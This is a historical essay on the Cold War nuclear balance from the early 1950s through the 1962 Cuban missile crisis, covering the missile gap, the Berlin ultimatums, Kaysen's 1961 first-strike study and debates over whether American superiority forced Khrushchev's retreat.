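Until about 1951, doubt that the United States could win was probably enough to explain why it did not attack. The Harmon committee had found that the atomic offensive would not win the war, and Nitze and his colleagues repeated the point when they rejected war. A declining state has no reason to attack early unless it has a good chance of winning soon. This explanation is weaker for later years because the American stockpile grew. By 1953 American bombers could have done far more damage than the committee had described, but the Soviet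 Union had perhaps 120 bombs by then, and some would probably have survived to hit Britain or the United States. There may never have been a year when an attack looked attractive, because by the time the United States had enough bombs to win, the Soviet Union may have had too many for it to win without heavy losses.

Eisenhower also doubted victory would be worth having. In 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what the United States would do with a ruined and starving country stretching from central Europe to the Pacific. He believed Soviet leaders did not want war either, because it would threaten their hold on power. If he was right, waiting was far less risky than the supporters of preventive war assumed.

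Trachtenberg has argued that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than most scholars realized. Jervis reports that two of the reviewers in the 2012 roundtable, Betts and Jost Dülffer, found him a bit too enthusiastic on the subject. Jervis also questions reading so much consistency into policy, since leaders often improvise. The evidence supports Trachtenberg's view that many people took the idea seriously, but it also supports the reviewers' doubts about how much it influenced presidents. Truman rejected it throughout. Eisenhower came closest to accepting it, in a private memorandum about circumstances he then worked to avoid. No known document shows either president ordering preparations for such a war.

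## 1957 to 1961: the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead and was not

In the early 1950s American officials worried that they would one day lose their lead, and in the autumn of 1957 many Americans concluded that they had. On August 26 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and on October 4 a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. The rocket worked, but it was a poor weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate launch sites, and could not stay fueled for long. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four launchers that could fire ICBMs at the United States.

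Between 1957 and 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice gave the western powers a deadline to settle the status of Berlin, and a White House adviser outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces.

### Five hundred bombers become five hundred missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints two accounts of that mistake, an internal history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan writes that American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that about twice as many existed. They knew the factory's floor space, and assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second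 factory would open. The official estimate for 1956 concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 such bombers within four or five years. American analysts believed that the Soviet Union aimed to attack the United States, and that it would need roughly that many bombers to do so.

CIA economists then looked at photographs of the bombers and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation required batches of ten.

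Sputnik ended this argument before it could lead anyone to question Soviet intentions. According to Kaplan, the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number. In November 1957 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

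The same month, a panel under Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had asked to study civil defense, gave him a secret report that Paul Nitze had helped draft. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and urged faster missile production and a national program of fallout shelters. The Washington Post reported on it in December under a headline about "grave peril". *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects the report to the Democrats' 1960 campaign over the missile gap.

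Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made a more careful argument in January 1959. He wrote that deterrence depended on how many American weapons would survive a Soviet first strike, not on how the two sides' missile numbers compared. This was right, and it is still the standard way to think about second-strike capability. But his conclusion that American forces were dangerously vulnerable depended on how many missiles the Soviets would have. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their results with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. Kaplan points out that they got their estimates from the Air Force and did not know that some other agencies expected only 50.

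### Proving that the missiles were not there

On February 5, 1959, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, although they had evidence to the contrary. American radar could track Soviet test flights, and it had detected only six ICBM tests by August 1958. An American manufacturer thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable. A year later the total was 25, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel decided that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies lowered their forecasts, though not nearly enough.

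The table compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers the CIA later established. The figures come from Bird and Bird, except those of September 1961, which come from a *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) that the State Department published.

| Date | Forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Forecast, June 1961 | Forecast, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
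|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The forecast for mid-1961, made only sixteen months earlier, was at least 35 times too high. By September 1961 the agencies had good enough information to forecast the mid-1963 figure correctly.

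Until then, nobody could show that the missiles did not exist. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that building a force of 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and ICBMs, answered that the Soviets were hiding their missiles, and gave briefings about barns and medieval monasteries where they thought the missiles might be. The U-2 spy plane had photographed too little of the country to settle the matter. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot one down on its way to Plesetsk, a suspected launch site in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped.

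Corona satellites replaced the U-2 within months. They took photographs on film, which they dropped to earth in capsules. After more than a dozen failures, a mission in August 1960 returned more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but an ICBM needed a large launch complex near a railway, which was hard to miss. In December a satellite photographed the complex at Plesetsk. As analysts learned what a real launch complex looked like, they could rule out suspected ones. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, also told them in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's great missile force was a hoax.

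By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller one. The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed and put the number of launchers at about 50. The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. Khrushchev could have destroyed London, Paris and Bonn with these missiles, although he was bluffing about the United States.

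### Eisenhower's doubts, and who gained from the gap

Eisenhower was skeptical of the missile gap early because he remembered the bomber estimates. In 1958 he told his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bombers they predicted. Goodpaster reviewed the estimates and reported that they had rested on a string of false assumptions, including the second factory. That August Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, told Eisenhower that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet missile program. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew. He meant intelligence from the U-2 and a radar in Turkey, but because he was keeping both secret, he could only ask the public to trust him. He knew that the evidence for the gap was poor, but he did not know that the gap was false, since satellites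 had not photographed enough of the Soviet Union to settle the question until the summer of 1961, after he had left office.

Symington's informant was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile and stood to sell more of them. Symington was preparing to run for president. The Air Force, which would get most of the money for new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, used the same data and gave the lowest. Their estimates were the most accurate, but they may have estimated low because they wanted the money for themselves.

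Self-interest does not fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA had no missile program to promote and also guessed far too high. In 1957 the agencies hardly disagreed. Soviet secrecy and Sputnik were enough to create the belief in a missile gap. Domestic politics better explains why so many people still believed in it after 1959, when the absence of expected test flights had already persuaded the CIA to lower its estimates.

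John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited site and not a strong source, reports that CIA director Allen Dulles had briefed him that July on how far the estimates differed. Kennedy took office in January 1961, and his officials examined the evidence within weeks. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that by February or March they had found the gap to be "in our favor". Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, embarrassed the White House by saying so to reporters. The pressure for more weapons continued anyway. John Eisenhower (1961), in *Memorandum of Conference with Former President Dwight D. Eisenhower*, recorded that McNamara visited his father in July to discuss what Congress and the public were demanding of the Defense Department after another Moscow air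 show.

Sputnik had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programs at once. Kennedy accelerated two of them, the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman ICBM, after his officials had concluded that the United States was ahead. An article excerpted by the History News Network calls his build-up the largest peacetime expansion of American military power. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and also placed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, within range of Moscow. Khrushchev had pretended to have a lead of this kind, and his boasts helped to give the United States one.

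### Two deadlines for Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin within six months. Otherwise he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and let it control the routes to the city. He had reasons unrelated to his missiles: East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin, about three million of them by 1961, and he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. But he probably also hoped that governments that believed in his missiles would be more willing to give way.

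Khrushchev's demand was dangerous because West Berlin could not be defended with conventional forces. Since 1954 the United States had relied on a policy of "massive retaliation". *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) explains that under this policy even a very limited attack could bring a massive nuclear response. Eisenhower neither conceded nor mobilized. NATO governments stayed united, and the deadline passed in May 1959 without a treaty.

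Khrushchev tried again when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, this time with a deadline of December. Kennedy had just been humiliated at the Bay of Pigs, where Cuban exiles trained by the CIA had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. He responded to Khrushchev's deadline by calling up about 150,000 reservists and reinforcing Berlin. On August 13 East German forces closed the border inside the city and began to build the wall that would divide it for 28 years, and Kennedy did not try to stop them. The wall caused Berliners suffering, but it probably made war less likely, because it stopped the flow of refugees that had been Khrushchev's most urgent reason for demanding a treaty.

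The boldness hypothesis can explain these ultimatums only if Khrushchev felt ahead, but he knew he had just a few ICBMs. He may still have thought that the larger trend was in his favor, and some American officials thought so too. In January 1961, the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 1–61* (1961) described the "imposing position" of the Soviet Union and a relative American decline. But in *Saturday, September 29, 1962*, a transcript of Kennedy's secret recordings, a participant in a White House meeting says that Khrushchev had felt until recently that things were going his way and that he "needn't take any risks", which is the opposite of what the boldness hypothesis predicts.

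Khrushchev's behavior partly fits both ideas. He made threats while he appeared to be ahead, but he let each deadline lapse rather than find out whether the Americans would fight. He might have been less careful if he had really had 200 ICBMs.

### Forty-one bombers

If Khrushchev had closed the routes to Berlin, the western powers planned to send ground forces to reopen them, in increasing numbers. Soviet forces could defeat each attempt, and the next step would have been the American nuclear war plan, SIOP-62. Its full version used about 2,300 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,400 weapons. The planners expected it to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population in the first three days alone. It also covered targets in China and eastern Europe, whether or not those countries were in the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives further estimates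 of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, asked whether any president would do this after three divisions had been beaten back at the German border. In his memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (September 5, 1961), he proposed that the military prepare a much smaller first strike. It would spare Soviet cities and hit the forces that could reach the United States. The Americans would then threaten the cities with the weapons they had kept in reserve.

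An annex worked out the numbers:

1. The first wave had to destroy 46 bomber bases and 16 aiming points at ICBM sites, 62 in all.
2. About a third of these, 21, lay close enough to another target for one bomber to attack both. That reduced the number of bombers needed to 41.
3. If a quarter of the aircraft failed to arrive, 55 would have to set out.
4. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many places, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of each other. An hour later, more aircraft would attack another 26 bases.

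The annex put Soviet deaths from the first wave at under a million, perhaps not much more than 500,000. It rated the chance of substantial success as "fair". But if the Soviets fired even a few megatons back at American cities, 5 to 13 million Americans would die.

The plan to disarm the Soviet Union with 41 bombers depended on it having very few ICBMs. Nobody could have proposed it if the Soviet Union had possessed the 140 to 200 launchers in the 1960 forecast. The evidence that removed the American fear of a Soviet surprise attack therefore also made an American surprise attack look possible. Kaysen proposed the strike for use only if fighting had already begun in Europe and was going badly, not as a preventive war.

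Kaysen also raised a danger that has received less attention. If a false alarm sent the American bombers toward the Soviet Union, they could fly for about six hours before reaching the line where they had to turn back. After returning, they would need roughly eight more hours before they could take off again, which would leave much of the force unready in the middle of a crisis. Commanders who knew this might resist concluding that an alarm was false once the bombers were in the air. Under the accident hypothesis, false alarms are mostly independent of politics, but the dispute over Berlin would have made it harder to recover from one.

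Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered a first strike in 1961. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz 2013) says his administration "strongly considered" one. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) says it did so briefly, and that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons. The documents support Burr's account. On September 19 Kennedy sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether the plan could leave out cities or China. The next day Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told him that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. Kennedy made no recorded reply to this, but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer was up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby, and as little as five minutes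 if they were fully prepared. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the existing plan, and Kennedy never got an alternative to it.

Schwarz's larger point is that Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect the Americans of considering a first strike. This does not depend on how Kennedy felt about Kaysen's version, because SIOP-62 already included an option for a preemptive attack.

### The speech and the tanks

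On October 17 Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that he would no longer insist on the December deadline. Four days later, with Kennedy's approval, Gilpatric gave a speech to business leaders in Virginia. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 heavy bombers and "tens of thousands" of vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could hit by striking first. In a 1986 interview kept by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech was aimed at the Soviet Union over Berlin and also at America's NATO allies.

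Gilpatric presented American superiority as a second-strike capability, which is meant to reassure. But a Soviet general could have reasoned that if the Americans could do that much damage with what was left after an attack, they could do far more by attacking first, and few of the slow Soviet missiles would survive to retaliate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* adds that Kennedy's officials had also begun to hint that they might use nuclear weapons first.

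The tank confrontation came less than a week after the speech, but it began with an argument about identity papers. On October 22 East German guards stopped an American diplomat on his way to the theater in East Berlin. Lucius Clay, who had wanted to send a convoy to the city in 1948 and was now back as Kennedy's representative, sent soldiers to escort American officials across the border, and then tanks. Soviet tanks arrived on October 27, and for about sixteen hours some ten tanks on each side faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, about a hundred yards apart. Kennedy contacted Khrushchev privately, and the next morning the Soviet tanks pulled back first.

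*Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of a biography of Nitze, describes both the Berlin and Cuban crises as times when the superpowers came "very close to nuclear war". That seems too strong for the tank standoff in Berlin, since both leaders wanted the tanks withdrawn and could tell each other so. It is more reasonable for the months before, when the closing of a road to West Berlin could have led step by step to the United States carrying out SIOP-62, its nuclear war plan.

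### The bluff, the fear and the exposure

The false impression of a Soviet lead probably did the most to raise the danger in these years. A Soviet leader might have put pressure on Berlin without it, as Stalin did in 1948, before he had an atomic bomb. But Khrushchev issued public ultimatums with deadlines, which Stalin had not done, and he had reason to think they would work because others believed he was ahead. The sequence resembles Wohlforth's cycle, with Sputnik as the apparent shift in power, although here the Soviet side knew the shift was partly an illusion.

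The American fear of the gap is a poor explanation for the crisis of 1961, because Kennedy's closest advisers had stopped believing in the gap by then. But the fear had a longer-lasting effect. It led the United States to build a force so much larger than the Soviet one that a first strike became worth studying.

Exposing the gap does not seem to have made 1961 more dangerous. Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline when Gilpatric spoke, and he did not renew it. On November 2 the National Security Council considered a draft statement for Kennedy that assured Americans "we have not lost our lead" (Smith, 1961, *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council, November 1*). But it was now public knowledge that the Soviet Union was behind, and American missiles were entering service much faster than Soviet ones. Seven months after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev decided to put missiles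 in Cuba.

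## 1962: the Soviet Union was behind and tried to catch up in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. Gilpatric had dispelled the idea of a missile gap the previous October by publicly describing the American lead, which Khrushchev had no way to disprove. An American U-2 photographed the launch sites on October 14, 1962. The resulting Cuban missile crisis is generally considered the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

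### Forty-two missiles, and forty more

The figures in the table come from *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), which lists each side's nuclear weapons. The American numbers are for the height of the crisis, when more weapons than usual were ready.

| October–November 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Weapons ready to use on the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 300 |
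| ICBMs | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine missiles on alert | 112 | 0 |
| Shorter-range missiles based within reach of the other's homeland | 105, in Britain, Italy and Turkey | 24 launchers in Cuba, of a planned 40 |
| Bombers | 1,479 | 160 |

The United States had about 12 weapons ready for every Soviet one. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kristensen and Norris (2012) allow for as many as 500 Soviet weapons, which would make the ratio 7 to 1. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the Cuban operation, later recalled that Khrushchev and his advisers thought the ratio was about 17 to 1.

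All but about 40 of the 300 Soviet weapons were bombs that slow aircraft would have had to carry past American and Canadian fighters, and Norris thinks few if any would have arrived. Khrushchev could count on only 42 ICBMs. Six of them, the same type as the rocket that launched Sputnik, took twenty hours to prepare. The balance was much closer in Europe, where the Soviet Union now had more than 550 medium-range missiles.

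Khrushchev planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba, with two missiles for each. The 24 launchers that arrived were for the SS-4, which could fly about 1,300 miles, far enough to reach Washington or Dallas. The other 16 were for the SS-5, which could fly 2,800 miles, but the ships carrying them turned back. If all 40 had become operational, the number of Soviet missiles that could hit the United States in a first salvo would have risen from 42 to 82. The number of warheads would have grown by only about a quarter, from about 300 to about 380, and the United States would still have led by nine to one.

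From Cuba, the SS-4s could reach 38 percent of the bases for the B-52, the main American long-range bomber, and the SS-5s could have reached all of them. A missile from Cuba would have taken about 13 minutes to hit Washington, and most American warning radars faced north. The deployment could therefore have made a Soviet first strike more damaging. It would have added less to the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American attack, because the launchers stood in the open, a short flight from Florida.

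### Why Khrushchev did it

The three main explanations for Khrushchev's decision are that he wanted to repair the nuclear balance, protect Cuba from an American invasion, or gain leverage over Berlin.

The missile numbers are the best evidence that Khrushchev wanted to repair the balance. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles but few ICBMs, so moving some medium-range missiles to Cuba was an inexpensive way to threaten the United States. He also had an American example to follow in the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, the last of which became operational in March 1962. He wrote in his memoirs that the idea came to him that May in Bulgaria, across the Black Sea from Turkey. He gave the defense of Cuba as his main reason, but added that the missiles would have equalized the balance of power.

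The fear of an invasion was reasonable. Kennedy had sponsored one at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and the CIA was still organizing sabotage in Cuba. Notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting of May 21, 1962, begin with how to help Cuba hold out, although they also describe the plan as an offensive policy. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), quotes a note Khrushchev wrote on a letter to Castro at the end of the crisis, in which he claimed that the operation had achieved its goal because the Americans had promised not to invade. But he was retreating, and had a strong reason to choose a goal he could say he had reached.

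The other forces Khrushchev sent are better evidence that he wanted to defend Cuba. By late October there were nearly 42,000 Soviet troops on the island, about four times the American estimate. They had 98 nuclear warheads for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and light bombers. These weapons were suited to destroying an invasion fleet and could do little or nothing to the American mainland. But a force meant only to stop an invasion did not need missiles that could hit Dallas, and missiles the Americans did not know about could not deter them.

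The evidence that Khrushchev sent the missiles to gain leverage over Berlin is mostly their timing. In September he told Stewart Udall, the American secretary of the interior, that he would leave Berlin alone until after the November elections, by which time the missiles should have been ready. Many of Kennedy's advisers expected Khrushchev to use them as a bargaining chip over Berlin. But when a Soviet diplomat suggested answering American pressure in Cuba with pressure on Berlin, Khrushchev angrily refused.

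Khrushchev's decision to send long-range missiles is best explained by his wish to repair the nuclear balance, and the troops and shorter-range weapons by his wish to protect an ally. In both cases he was trying to avoid a loss. He could have lost the only communist government in the Americas, and he had already lost the reputation for nuclear strength that he had used since Sputnik. This fits prospect theory, and unlike many applications of the theory, this one has some support in a document from before the decision.

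Khrushchev also misjudged how the Americans would respond. Kennedy warned on September 4 that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and a week later the Soviet news agency said the country had no need to base nuclear weapons abroad, according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*. The first SS-4 missiles reached Cuba within days of Kennedy's warning. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concluded that Khrushchev changed his mind about the likely American response while the missiles were arriving. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), six of Kennedy's former advisers, including Rusk and McNamara, wrote that an earlier and clearer American warning would probably have prevented the crisis.

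Poor Soviet planning made the missiles' discovery likely. Preble and Ruiz cite Soviet records declassified in 2022 showing that officers who inspected Cuba saw at once that its sparse palm trees could not hide missiles. Nobody told Khrushchev, and the troops brought camouflage nets colored for Russian forests.

### A threat that Kennedy did not consider military

Kennedy saw the photographs on October 16 and gathered a group of advisers called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They deliberated in secret for six days. Prologue Magazine lists their main options: bomb the missile sites, invade Cuba, send Khrushchev a private ultimatum, or start with a naval blockade.

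McNamara said that the missiles did "not at all" change the strategic balance. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, because they had a different idea of what the balance was for. The Soviet Union could already destroy some American cities after being attacked, and forty more launchers made little difference to that ability. But missiles close to American bomber bases mattered a good deal to how many bombers would survive a Soviet first strike.

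According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed with McNamara that the missiles in Cuba did not really increase the military threat. Kennedy was nevertheless willing to risk war rather than leave them there. He had publicly said he would not tolerate them, congressional elections were three weeks away, and he expected allies and opponents to read acceptance as weakness. In a television interview that December, he said the missiles would have changed the balance of power politically: "It would have appeared to, and appearances contribute to reality."

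Kennedy chose a blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He announced it on October 22 and said the United States would answer any missile launched from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union.

American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3 during the speech, on a scale of readiness where 5 is normal and 1 means war. On October 24 Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, and its commander, Thomas Power, decided on his own to address his forces over an uncoded channel so that the Soviets would hear him. The number of B-52s taking off each day on airborne alert rose from 12 to 66, and 183 smaller bombers scattered to 32 airfields, some of them civilian. The command had about 1,400 weapons ready on October 19 and more than 2,900 by November 4.

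### The secret trade

By October 26 Khrushchev was looking for a way out. He wrote to Kennedy that war "ends only when it has rolled through cities and villages", and offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added a second condition, that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy thought most people would consider exchanging the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba "a very fair trade". The Jupiters were obsolete and stood on open ground, where a sniper could have disabled one. Bundy warned that America's allies would conclude the United States was trading away their defense for its own. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave within a few months, provided the Soviets kept the deal secret.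 Robert Kennedy also said the United States needed an answer the next day. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21, while the two governments argued over Soviet bombers in Cuba. The Soviet Union had planned to leave its short-range nuclear weapons on the island and eventually hand them to Castro. The Americans did not know about the warheads, so nobody was pressing the Soviets to remove them. Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, spent most of November in Havana. He and Khrushchev both became convinced that it would be unsafe to give Castro the weapons. The warheads left for the Soviet Union on December 1. Crews took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey the following April.

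Because the trade was secret, the public saw a simple American victory. Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other had "blinked" became the standard summary. It referred to Soviet ships stopping at the quarantine line on October 24, but Khrushchev had ordered them to turn back the day before, and they were more than 500 nautical miles away. Kennedy did not even tell his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, about the Jupiters. Bundy later admitted that the secrecy had misled Kennedy's successors into thinking that standing firm had been enough.

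### What neither leader controlled

Saturday, October 27, was the most dangerous day of the crisis. That morning a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Slantchev (2014) notes in a chronology in *National Security Strategy* that a Soviet officer was responsible. Moscow had not authorized the attack. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

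Another U-2 strayed over Siberia the same day because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which was routine at the time (Blanton, *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*), so a pilot could have used a nuclear weapon in a confrontation that began by mistake.

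The B-59 incident is the most famous of these episodes, and popular accounts often simplify it. Four Soviet submarines were near Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships tracked one of them, the B-59, whose batteries were nearly empty, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal it to surface. In Preble and Ruiz's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to launch the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused to give the consent Savitsky needed.

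The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different sequence, largely from an interview with the captain of another submarine in the group:

1. The B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew just above it with searchlights, firing their cannons near it.
2. Savitsky, dazzled and convinced that war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.
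3. A signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly.
4. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realized that the Americans were signaling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down.
5. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo, and the submarine signaled to the Americans to stop.

Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, places the outburst before the submarine surfaced. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would die but sink them all, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov's only known public statement, from 1997, leaves out his own part and does not confirm that anyone gave an order about a nuclear weapon. The witnesses disagree too much for anyone to be confident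 that one man's veto prevented a launch. But several of them agree that the exhausted captain thought of using his nuclear torpedo, which American officials did not know he had.

The Americans' ignorance of the warheads in Cuba was probably even more dangerous. McNamara thought none had arrived, but there were 158 on the island or aboard a ship in port. American forces were preparing to attack within days if Khrushchev did not give way. Kristensen and Norris think Soviet troops would most likely have responded by using short-range nuclear weapons against the landing beaches and the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Norris describes a continuing dispute over whether the Soviet commander ever had permission to fire them without orders from Moscow. The weapons probably had no locks to stop the troops from firing them without permission.

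The American side had similar problems. In April Kennedy had forbidden crews in Europe to load nuclear bombs onto one type of fighter because the bombs had no electronic locks, and on October 27 his generals persuaded him to lift the ban. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews were preparing test missiles for war and fitting them with nuclear warheads. At four in the morning on October 26, the base launched an unarmed ICBM on a scheduled test.

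### Did superiority make Khrushchev retreat?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has made the fullest recent case that American nuclear superiority mattered in the crisis. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center explains in *The Logic of Nuclear Superiority* (2018) that Kroenig builds on the familiar argument that the side with less to lose in a nuclear war can run more risk in a crisis. C. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary and a member of the ExComm, also believed that superiority mattered: "Our nuclear preponderance was essential."

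A little arithmetic shows both the force of this argument and its weak point. Suppose that winning a confrontation is worth V to a country, that nuclear war would cost it C, and that giving way is worth 0. If standing firm brings a chance p of war, and otherwise wins, it is worth (1 − p)V − pC. This is better than giving way as long as

p < V / (V + C).

Suppose V is 1 for both sides, and the loss from war is 49 for the Americans and 99 for the Soviets. The Americans would then tolerate up to a 2 percent risk of war, and the Soviets only 1 percent. If the risk seems to be 1.5 percent, the Soviets retreat.

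If war were ten times worse for both sides, the Americans would still tolerate twice as much risk as the Soviets, but the limits would fall to about 0.2 and 0.1 percent, and no leader can tell such small risks apart. Differences in motivation could also cancel the American advantage. In the original example, if winning were worth twice as much to the Soviets, they would tolerate almost the same 2 percent risk as the Americans.

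Preble and Ruiz argue that Kennedy experienced the crisis much as he would have in the version with the higher costs. On October 16 he asked his advisers what difference the new missiles made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me". He kept looking for ways to avoid fighting and gave up the Jupiters against the advice of most of the ExComm. Preble and Ruiz conclude that superiority gave him no usable leverage. They sharply distinguish deterrence, which needs only enough surviving weapons to do terrible damage, from compellence, for which they think even a large lead is of little help.

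*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces how individual ExComm members reasoned and finds that their policy choices depended heavily on whether they thought the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rusk, McNamara and four other advisers wrote in 1982 that none of them had looked to the nuclear balance for comfort. They credited the outcome to conventional superiority around Cuba, where the United States could blockade or invade and the Soviet Union could do little about it.

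Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The advisers were writing twenty years later, during another argument about whether the United States needed more nuclear weapons, and several of them opposed a build-up. Preble and Ruiz dismiss Rusk's boast partly because, they say, he did not know about the Jupiter trade, but he had attended the small meeting that approved it. They also compare the missiles in Cuba with 3,350 warheads in the Soviet strategic arsenal, but that figure covers the whole Soviet stockpile. Their main point still holds with a smaller figure, because 300 weapons, or even 42, would have been enough to deter Kennedy.

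A more serious difficulty is that we cannot infer from Kennedy's state of mind why Khrushchev gave way. The American lead could have frightened Khrushchev even if it gave Kennedy no comfort. Trachtenberg's *Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1985) examined this possibility using newly released records of the ExComm's meetings. He found little sign that Americans took a hard line because they knew they had more warheads. But the United States put its nuclear forces on a very visible alert and the Soviet Union apparently did not, and he suggested that Soviet leaders were afraid of provoking an American first strike. He concluded that the nuclear balance did matter in 1962, but warned against inferring much from this about what policy should be.

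Later evidence complicates Trachtenberg's observation. The Soviet government canceled leave and ordered higher readiness on October 23, and on November 21 it announced that its missile forces were returning from full combat readiness to normal training. So the Soviets went on some kind of alert, but nobody outside Russia knows how far it went.

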